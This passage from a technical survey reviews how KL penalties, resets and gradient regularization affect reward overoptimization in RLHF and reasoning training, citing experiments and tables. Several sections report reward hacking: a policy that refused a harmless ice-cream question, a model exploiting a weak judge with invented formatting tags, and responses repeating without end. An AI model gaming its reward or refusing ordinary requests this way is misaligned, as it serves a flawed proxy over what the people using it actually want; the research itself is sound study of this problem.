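The formula R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL, also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't show which formula in d is right, and the two differ greatly far beyond the peak.

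A small KL budget did not stop models from exploiting simple features. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the implied reward in small models and in models with a small KL budget. They suggest that a model that can change only a little learns the easiest feature, in this case length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimization, and the corrected model did worse at small KL distances.

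Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs showed a clear relationship with the win rate. One reason is that DPO never samples from the policy, so the loss does not measure how the policy treats responses outside the dataset. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data might contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that puts nearly all of it on C and splits the rest evenly. Changing β cannot separate the two policies, because β multiplies a difference between A and B that is zero in both cases.

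### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps but did not find a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is admissible (a candidate answer) with probability p. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the prompt.

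The limit on what M comparisons can teach follows from counting. They involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a new prompt. The data reveal nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The largest of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Together with the bound σ√(2K), this gives

```
gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
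```

The same limit applies when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to it. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses, and the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are large. With ample data, this value and the limit differ by a factor of at most about √2.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p stands for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. With p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of about 4.6 nats and a million support about 9.2. A trainer can't easily measure p, but ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever p is. So a trainer who has found the best budget for one dataset can use the rule to predict the best budget for a larger dataset of the same kind.

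The theorem gives an upper bound on true reward but does not predict that true reward falls as the KL budget grows. Its construction assumes that the proxy reward is the best estimate of each response's true reward given the data. The policy's average true reward therefore equals its average proxy reward, and an overly large budget brings no gain but does no harm. Overoptimization is a risk with real reward models because their scores are not the best possible estimates.

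Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. On 128 new prompts, they applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the same samples. They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach.

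They fitted a straight line to this peak reward against each of four functions of M. The table gives R², the share of variance that each fit explains, for four of their ten settings. To make the noisy labels, they drew each preference at random with a probability that depended on the gap in gold reward. This flipped about a third of the labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
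|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fit significantly better. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant in any setting, and log M fit slightly better with noisy labels.

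Log M and √log M are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range. If both are rescaled to match at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points. The choice matters more beyond this range. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of that rise under √log M and 74% under log M.

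Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak to M, but not its location, so the rule that the budget should grow like log(pM) still rests on the theory. They picked the best number of samples using gold scores, which a trainer would not have. They did not train any policies, and they leave human preferences to future work. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget in nats from this rule probably can't be applied directly to a PPO or GRPO run.

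### Lost skills and KL distance

Gold reward measures only the task being trained, but a policy can also lose other skills as it drifts. The constant c in β* = c/reliability stands for this kind of harm. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied this loss of skills by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. The paper compared reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, against supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers.

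When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language model runs. In a small image-classification problem, which allowed many more runs, it explained 96%. Changes in the model's weights explained 34% to 58%.

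These figures are for the forward KL, which averages over the original model's outputs. The usual penalty uses the reverse KL, which explained 93% in the image problem, so the direction made little difference there.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depended on the KL distance itself or only on the training method. In the image problem, they computed the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence and fine-tuned a model on them with supervised learning. That model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

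They argue that reinforcement learning inherently favors nearby solutions because it only reweights responses the model already produces. With a reward of 1 or 0, they prove under idealized conditions that it ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. This policy is the reference restricted to its correct responses, provided the model can represent it. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q), where q is the reference's success rate. For a prompt that the reference gets right 20% of the time, that is 1.6 nats, and at 5% it is 3 nats. With an accurate verifiable reward, a policy can in principle reach perfect accuracy at a modest distance from the reference without a KL penalty.

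*Retaining by Doing* (2025), an independent test across several models, methods and datasets, found a looser link between the same quantities. The correlation between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variance, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. The test estimated KL from only 100 examples, so measurement error may explain part of the difference between the two results. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why drift on one task should damage others, and they did not test very large models. Neither result shows how much forgetting a given β prevents.

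## Experiments that vary the penalty against imperfect rewards

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty determines where a run stops on the curve of true reward but does not raise the curve. Other researchers have varied β across rewards and algorithms and scored the policies with human raters, gold reward models, stronger language models or exact answer checks. In some of these experiments, a penalty improved the policy even though the researchers stopped every run near its best point. In others, no value of β worked well.

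### Human ratings and lost skills in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports labeler ratings of InstructGPT policies trained with PPO at different KL coefficients (β). Ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

Training also made the models worse at reading comprehension. On the SQuAD benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model scored 69.8 with worked examples in its prompt, and the policy trained with PPO scored 52.0. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent such declines by raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times their default, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The declines on SQuAD and on DROP, a similar benchmark, remained, and reward on validation prompts fell sharply.

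The reference in this test was the original pretrained model. The usual reference, the model after supervised fine-tuning, could not have restored the SQuAD score, because the small model had already lost 12 points on SQuAD before reinforcement learning began. Unlike the penalty, mixing ordinary text prediction on pretraining data into the reinforcement learning did work, and it brought the largest model back to 69.9. A likely reason is that the KL penalty acts only on the prompts in the run, while pretraining text covers a far wider range. A trainer who wants the penalty to protect a skill probably has to include prompts that use it.

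### A sweep that measured instability

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, swept β for a PPO baseline with 7 billion parameters:

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.13 |

The best value of β was 0.2, but this is little evidence about overoptimization. The scores come from a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, which rated responses much as the reward model used in training did. A policy that exactly optimized the objective would earn the most proxy reward at β = 0, so the low scores on the left of the table mean that those runs failed to optimize even the proxy. Mukobi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also took every other setting from their best earlier configuration, which used β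 = 0.2, so the comparison favours that value. Each score averages 400 responses, so the difference between the scores at 0.2 and 0.25 could be noise.

SuperHF samples 16 responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, adding a KL penalty. It doesn't use reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the model earned the highest reward by giving nearly the same reply to everything. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, for example, it answered that the conversation violated community standards. With β = 0.35, the replies stayed about as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower.

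GPT-4 rated policies trained with different KL coefficients for relevance, bias, needless refusals and reward gaming. A wide range of middle values scored well, but the ratings were too noisy to rank those values. The range that gave both high reward and varied replies was wider when training started from an instruction-tuned model. SuperHF uses the forward KL, so its coefficients are not comparable with those of the PPO baseline.

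### Reward models too weak for any coefficient

In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a model has to combine N numbers to reach a target K. When the reward was an exact check, PPO improved steadily without a KL penalty (β = 0). With a learned reward model, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. A strong KL penalty stopped the policy from learning, and a weak one let its performance fall. The paper's remedy was to restrict the policy to tokens that have high probability under the reference model.

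*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers an explanation for such failures. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on small proxy reward models and scored with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Across several KL coefficients, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The proxy picked the better response in 76% of comparisons when the policy's response used only tokens that were plausible given the preference data, and in 58% when it contained other tokens.

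KL distance does not distinguish a policy that moves far within the range the preference data cover from one that leaves that range after a short move. The paper's method gives the lowest possible value to tokens outside the range and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. With this method, gold reward kept rising at KL distances where the penalized policies had already got worse. So the best KL distance depends partly on the direction the policy moves, which a single coefficient cannot control.

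A better reward model allows a weaker penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 by default and found that runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better at 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models did not improve at the lower value. The direction agrees with β* = c/reliability. Under that formula, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 corresponds to a reliability about 1.5 times as high.

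Small sweeps can easily miss such differences. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied β for PPO and for a new algorithm on a 1-billion-parameter model. Reward did not rise smoothly with KL distance, even though it was scored by the same reward model used in training, and the paper attributes this to training noise. A language model also judged the responses, but it only compared the two algorithms at each β, on 32 prompts per dataset, so its judgments can't be used to rank the values of β.

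### Fixed penalties, schedules and resets

The most complete recent comparison is by Ackermann and colleagues. In their summarization experiments, they used a gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels to provide the proxy reward. They used the gold model to measure how often each policy's summary beat the one in the dataset. The fixed penalty is the best from their sweep, and the resets replace the reference model every 200 steps.

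| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed β | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the models gained 8 to 16 points from resets, and the fourth gained nothing. The smallest Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed penalty.

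Ackermann and colleagues also tested a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses β/i in round i, which in theory has the same optimum as resetting the reference. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the schedule did clearly better than a fixed β but worse than resetting.

Their explanation is that the two methods lead the policy to different kinds of optimum. Suppose a reward model gives one summary a high score and a nearly identical one a much lower score. If small changes in wording rarely change a summary's real quality, at least one of those scores must be wrong. A policy that relies on such scores sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to its weights would greatly reduce its reward. On a flat peak, the same change would barely affect the reward, and the scores around it are more likely to be right.

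The training logs fit this account. After each reset, the reward climbed quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The loss of reward when the weights were randomly disturbed also shrank, as did the reward model's error on the policy's current summaries, measured against the gold model. Each new round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. Resets did not help DPO, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

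This evidence is only suggestive, because several things change together as a round converges. Rounds that stopped before converging could also explain part of the gap. A penalty measured from a recent copy may also be easier to estimate, since the log-ratios between the two models stay small. Resets also need many more gradient steps.

### Penalizing the gradient instead of the distance

If flat optima are the reason resets work, a trainer could aim for them directly. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting the squared size of the reward gradient from the objective, with a coefficient γ in place of β and no reference model:

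```
maximize   E[ r ] − γ · ‖ gradient of E[ r ] ‖²
```

Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the training loss, at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small distance ε along g and compute the gradient again on the same responses, giving g′.
3. Restore the weights and update them with g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε.

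If g′ is close to g, the surface is flat and the correction is small. On the hardware used, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

They compared it with the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the preferences for training the reward model and judged the results against reference responses, so its preferences stand in for the true reward.

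| Qwen 2.5 model | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. The penalty still added 4 to 9 points, though it should have added nothing if it were only a substitute for early stopping. This conflicts with what Gao and colleagues found, possibly because their runs used PPO, which limits the size of each update, while Ackermann's made a single update per batch with no such limit. An unpenalized run may then have passed its best point too quickly, or never reached a good one.

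Scores varied much more between repeated experiments than between methods. The whole process was run three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new starting policy and a new reward model. The fixed KL penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and gradient regularization scored 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. The averages were 30.4%, 30.6% and 32.6%, so resets did about as well as the fixed penalty. Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model, and gradient regularization did best in the other two.

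### An exact checker and a weak judge

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with two versions of the reward. In one, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. In both versions, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting. The KL penalty used β = 0.05 throughout. The table gives accuracy on test problems, with the standard deviation over three runs where available.

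| Reward and model | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Exact checker, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Weak judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Weak judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

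With an exact checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the weak judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to far below its starting level, and by then its training reward was unrelated to mathematics. Without the penalty, the smaller model exploited the judge by adding excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty improved the smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points with this judge, which is within the noise of three runs.

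The same β was therefore harmful, irrelevant or essential depending on the reward and the model, as β* = c/reliability broadly predicts. The size of the effects is harder to explain. The closest policy to the smaller model that always answers correctly is about log(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, away. If β applies to the KL of a whole response, the penalty for that distance is 0.18 units of reward, compared with a reward of 2 for a correct answer. Such a small penalty can hardly have changed the optimum, so it probably lowered accuracy by slowing the training.

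By the same arithmetic, the protection against the weak judge looks less secure. At β = 0.05, a trick that adds one unit of reward improves the penalized objective as long as it adds less than 20 nats of drift. The penalized optimum may well include the trick, and a longer run might have found it.

### Limits of gradient regularization

Gradient regularization had the highest accuracy in every row of the maths table, but the comparison was not quite even. Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for the runs with gradient regularization and for those without any regularization, but they took β from their earlier experiments without tuning it. A better β might have narrowed the gap. They did not test a KL penalty on MATH, a harder benchmark, where accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it.

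The method also did worse than the KL penalty in the setting that motivated it. On summarization with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best of four values of γ gave a win rate of 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% for resets. These were single runs meant for comparing design choices, so they may understate the method. The other three values of γ scored between 47.6% and 55.5%, so γ needs tuning as much as β does.

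The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes little between similar responses. The second assumption can fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the method could make hacking worse if the proxy has a peak that is flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates every long answer might have such a peak, since no small change in wording would reveal the error. Gradient regularization also doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference, so it doesn't directly protect skills that the reward ignores.

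### Why the best coefficient differs between studies

The best values in these sweeps run from 0.01 or 0.02 for InstructGPT to 0.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm and 0.2 for the PPO baseline of Mukobi and colleagues. This twentyfold range must partly come from differences in reward scale. Mukobi and colleagues found that rescaling their rewards to a standard spread helped. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, however, reports that its PPO runs were robust to reward models with very different output ranges. The optimum of the penalized objective depends on the reward's scale, so this robustness suggests that the runs ended well short of that optimum.

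Reward accuracy differs just as much between studies, and the maths experiments isolate its effect best. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same penalty lowered the score by half a point when an exact checker gave the reward, but raised it by 54 points when a weak judge did.

Damage can appear late in training, so a sweep needs to use runs as long as the final training run, or use an early-stopping rule based on an independent measure. A sweep on *(N,K)-Puzzle* that stopped at 2,500 steps would have favoured a weak penalty, since accuracy with the learned reward was still rising then. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the training of their 1.3-billion-parameter model from 256,000 to 512,000 episodes, its scores on SQuAD and DROP went from above those of GPT-3 to slightly below.

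## Experiments in reasoning training

When a program checks the final answer, the usual reason for a KL penalty mostly disappears. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so there are few overrated responses for the policy to exploit, and β* = c/reliability falls to about c, the harm done by each nat of drift. The tilted policy then has a simple form. If the reference solves a problem with probability q, the tilted policy solves it with probability

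```
p = q · exp(1/β) / ( q · exp(1/β) + 1 − q )
```

| Reference's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 88% | 99.98% | above 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 22% | 99.6% | above 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 69% | 99.998% |

The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the policy keeps the reference model's mix of correct solutions and drops the wrong ones. If β applies to the KL of the whole response, a value of 0.05 or less hardly changes the optimal policy unless correct answers are extremely rare. Large effects at such values probably come from how the penalty changes the course of training.

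GRPO weakens the penalty further on hard problems because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards across the responses to the same prompt. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, a correct answer scores 2 units above a wrong one. If only one is correct, the gap is 4.1 units. A β of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.05 on the first problem and 0.024 on the second.

The check is exact only for the final answers to the training problems. The goal is correct answers to new problems, and a policy can improve on the training set in ways that don't carry over. The two other reasons for the penalty, protecting existing skills and stabilizing training, still apply.

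### Training without a penalty

The clearest evidence for dropping the penalty comes from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had no earlier fine-tuning, using PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, with a KL term added to the loss, and with neither. Using neither gave the best average score on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the longest responses. They plot these results as curves without reporting scores or values of β, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a smaller coefficient would work as well.

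Models often solve hard problems by working through more steps, which makes their responses longer. A KL penalty in the reward discourages length, since every token adds to the KL divergence. If a policy drifts by 0.02 nats per token and β is 0.005, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2 to the penalty, and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1, which is the whole reward for a correct answer.

The 32-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty scored 48.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year. A model that DeepSeek trained from the same base scored 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps. The unpenalized model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 55.1 to 74.4. This is some evidence that the penalty isn't needed to protect other skills, although MMLU-Pro also tests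 the kind of reasoning the model was trained on.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO published in 2025, also leave out the KL term. To keep the policy's choices varied, DAPO instead lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% or fall by up to 20% before clipping removes the incentive to change it further, and it skips prompts that the policy always or never solves. According to Shah and colleagues, the argument for leaving out the penalty is that the policy can explore more and the trainer needs less memory.

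*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists both among the projects that did well without the penalty. It also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and reported large improvements. Good results without the penalty show that those recipes don't need it, but not that it does harm.

The survey also describes a test of the penalty by the developers of Skywork-OR1, on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With a KL term in the loss, the divergence soon fell close to zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off. The penalty was evidently too strong for the reward to move the policy, so the result is evidence against a penalty of that strength more than against KL penalties in general.

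### A small penalty with resets

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for long runs in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* report. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also taught from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, with programs checking the answers. They kept a KL term in the loss with β = 0.0001, and training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

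Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices of next token are. When entropy collapses, all the responses to a prompt look alike, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. A β of 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did DAPO's looser clipping and an entropy bonus. The final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's changes. They compared these options by their training curves, so the penalty's separate contribution to the final scores is unknown.

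As training continued, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy updates shrank. Extending the first run also caused a sudden drop in coding performance. Scores rose again after the reference model was reset and the optimizer's memory of past gradients was cleared. Over eight successive runs, average scores increased by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

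Liu and colleagues cleared the optimizer's memory at the same time as the reset, which could explain part of the recovery. Between runs, they also added data, changed the reward and doubled the number of responses per prompt. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had ignored. They timed the resets using a validation set that included parts of the final benchmarks, which probably inflates those benchmark scores somewhat.

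The penalty also didn't prevent one kind of reward hacking. During the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the policy repeated its answers and never stopped. Liu and colleagues fixed this by penalizing responses that didn't end properly.

They suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models, while a model that already reasons well has abilities that the penalty can preserve. Other tests don't support this explanation. The Skywork model had the same kind of training but did worse with the penalty. Hu and colleagues also tested a Llama model that they describe as fine-tuned on reasoning examples, and it too did best without a KL term.

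### Four ways to code the penalty

Coefficients from these studies are hard to compare because the same β can produce different updates. Shah and colleagues tested two formulas for estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. K1 is the plain log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. K3 is the less noisy formula that is never negative:

```
K1 = −log r
K3 = r − 1 − log r        where r = reference's probability / policy's probability
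```

Both estimates have the same average, but training uses their gradients. A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, which makes tokens with a high estimate less probable, or put the estimate in the loss and differentiate the formula, as GRPO does with K3. Neither method gives the full gradient in general, because the policy's parameters affect both the value of the formula and which tokens the policy samples.

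Two tokens show the difference. The policy gives the first a probability of 0.01 where the reference gives 0.5, and it gives the second 0.5 where the reference gives 0.01. An anchor to the reference should make the first token more probable and the second less probable. The table gives the direction and size of the push on each token when the policy samples it, as a multiple of β.

| Formula and placement | Neglected token | Overused token | Training on fresh samples |
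|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | up 3.9 | down 3.9 | stable |
| K3 in the loss | up 49 | down 0.98 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | down 1 | down 1 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | down 45 | down 2.9 | collapsed |

K1 in the reward gives the exact gradient of the KL divergence. K1 in the loss pushes every sampled token down equally, and these pushes cancel over many samples, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from tokens it has already neglected. K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction but acts like the forward KL at each token, so it mostly penalizes dropping tokens the reference prefers.

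Shah and colleagues tested all four versions on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the loss made the Llama runs unstable at every value except 0.1. Both stable versions did worse as β increased, and the tilted-policy formula predicts a lower performance ceiling at 0.3 and 1.

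At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss with both models:

| Model | Relative gain on mathematics | Relative gain on college physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16% | 4% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gains over K3 in the loss to the exact gradient. In a test at β = 0.1, putting K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the exact gradient, beat putting K3 in the loss alone, which supports this explanation. But equal coefficients don't mean equally strong penalties. K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference as measured by forward KL, and smaller penalties did better throughout, so part of its disadvantage may be that it was stricter. Because the gains are relative to K3 in the loss, they don't show that a penalty improves results outside mathematics compared with no penalty.

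In another test on fresh samples, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. It scored best with no penalty, and β = 0.1 lowered its score however the penalty was implemented. Penalties helped only when training used old samples. They stabilized training on a number puzzle when the responses came from copies of the policy 5, 10 or 20 updates old. A β of 0.005 was enough, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. In the one such comparison on mathematics, training with K1 in the reward also gave higher scores.

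Using K3 in the loss may also explain why a β of 0.0001 came to dominate the updates in NVIDIA's long run. The push on a token the policy has made unlikely is about β · r, which has no upper limit. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, r is 500,000 and the push is 50, far larger than the normalized rewards. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a long run samples billions of tokens. Resetting the reference returns r to 1 for every token.

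### The missing importance weight

Another fault in GRPO's penalty comes from reusing samples. If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.3, the token should count three times as much in any average over the current policy's outputs. GRPO applies this factor, the importance weight, to the reward but not to the KL penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out the omission in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* and derived corrected versions, which they call regularized policy gradient (RPG).

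The weight matters even on the first update, when it equals 1, because it changes as the policy changes. Differentiating the weight times K3 gives the sum of the two K3 pushes in the earlier table. For the neglected token, an upward push of 49 and a downward push of 45 leave a net upward push of 3.9, exactly the push from K1 in the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore found the same omission that makes GRPO's penalty inexact on fresh samples.

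Shah and colleagues apply their correction token by token. They note that an exact penalty on whole responses would need the product of all the token weights, which is very noisy. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every weight is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every weight is 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the last step, with the best score during training in brackets. "REINFORCE" marks versions that treat the weighted reward as a constant when computing the gradient.

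| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% (44.0%) | 33.5% (40.6%) |
| DAPO, no KL term | 54.4% (57.4%) | 44.7% (47.4%) |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.4% (61.8%) | 47.0% (48.7%) |
| RPG, reverse KL | 45.4% (52.6%) | 52.6% (49.4%) |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.1% (59.6%) | 48.3% (50.3%) |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.1% (57.8%) | 50.7% (52.1%) |

One entry must contain an error, because its last score (52.6%) is higher than its best score (49.4%). The differences from DAPO are also small for 30-problem exams, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

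The scores are weak evidence about the effect of the importance weight, because the RPG runs also differed from the GRPO run in their clipping and reference model. Zhang and colleagues penalize distance from the sampling policy and replace it with the current policy after a set number of steps, or whenever the average KL per token passes a target. They describe this as a trust region. Their results support limiting how far each round of updates moves the policy, but the experiments don't test a corrected penalty on distance from the original model.

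### Falling accuracy with an exact check

A policy can get worse on new problems while its training reward keeps rising, even when the reward comes from an exact check. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *ARMOR* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained with DAPO, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 steps and then declined. They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and continued training with different values of β.

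With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly at most and then fell, so the penalty only delayed the decline. With β = 1, accuracy did not change. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly. The results were similar with K3 and with K2, which instead estimates the KL as half the squared log-ratio.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. If the reference uses ten solution methods equally often and the policy puts 99% of its probability on one of them, the reverse KL is 2.2 nats and the forward KL is 3.8. If the policy concentrates further, to 99.99%, the reverse KL rises only to 2.3, while the forward KL more than doubles to 8.0. The reverse KL therefore increases little as the policy loses the last alternatives. In their measurements, a larger β shrank the reverse KL much more than the forward KL.

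This explanation fits K2 better than K3. When K3 is used in the loss, its average gradient is that of the forward KL at each token, which should protect the neglected methods. But the penalty acts only on tokens that the policy samples. A first step with a probability of 0.00001 comes up about once in 100,000 attempts, so the policy may lose a method long before K3 can restore it. Both penalties may also have failed because the policy was memorizing patterns in the training problems, which limiting its distance from the reference model slows but does not prevent.

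The alternative, ARMOR, adds one response from the reference model, checked for correctness, to each group of 16, so training continues to include examples of the reference's successful methods. ARMOR also replaces the policy in the update formula with a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger changes to tokens that are more likely under the reference. Generating the extra responses adds about 25% overhead.

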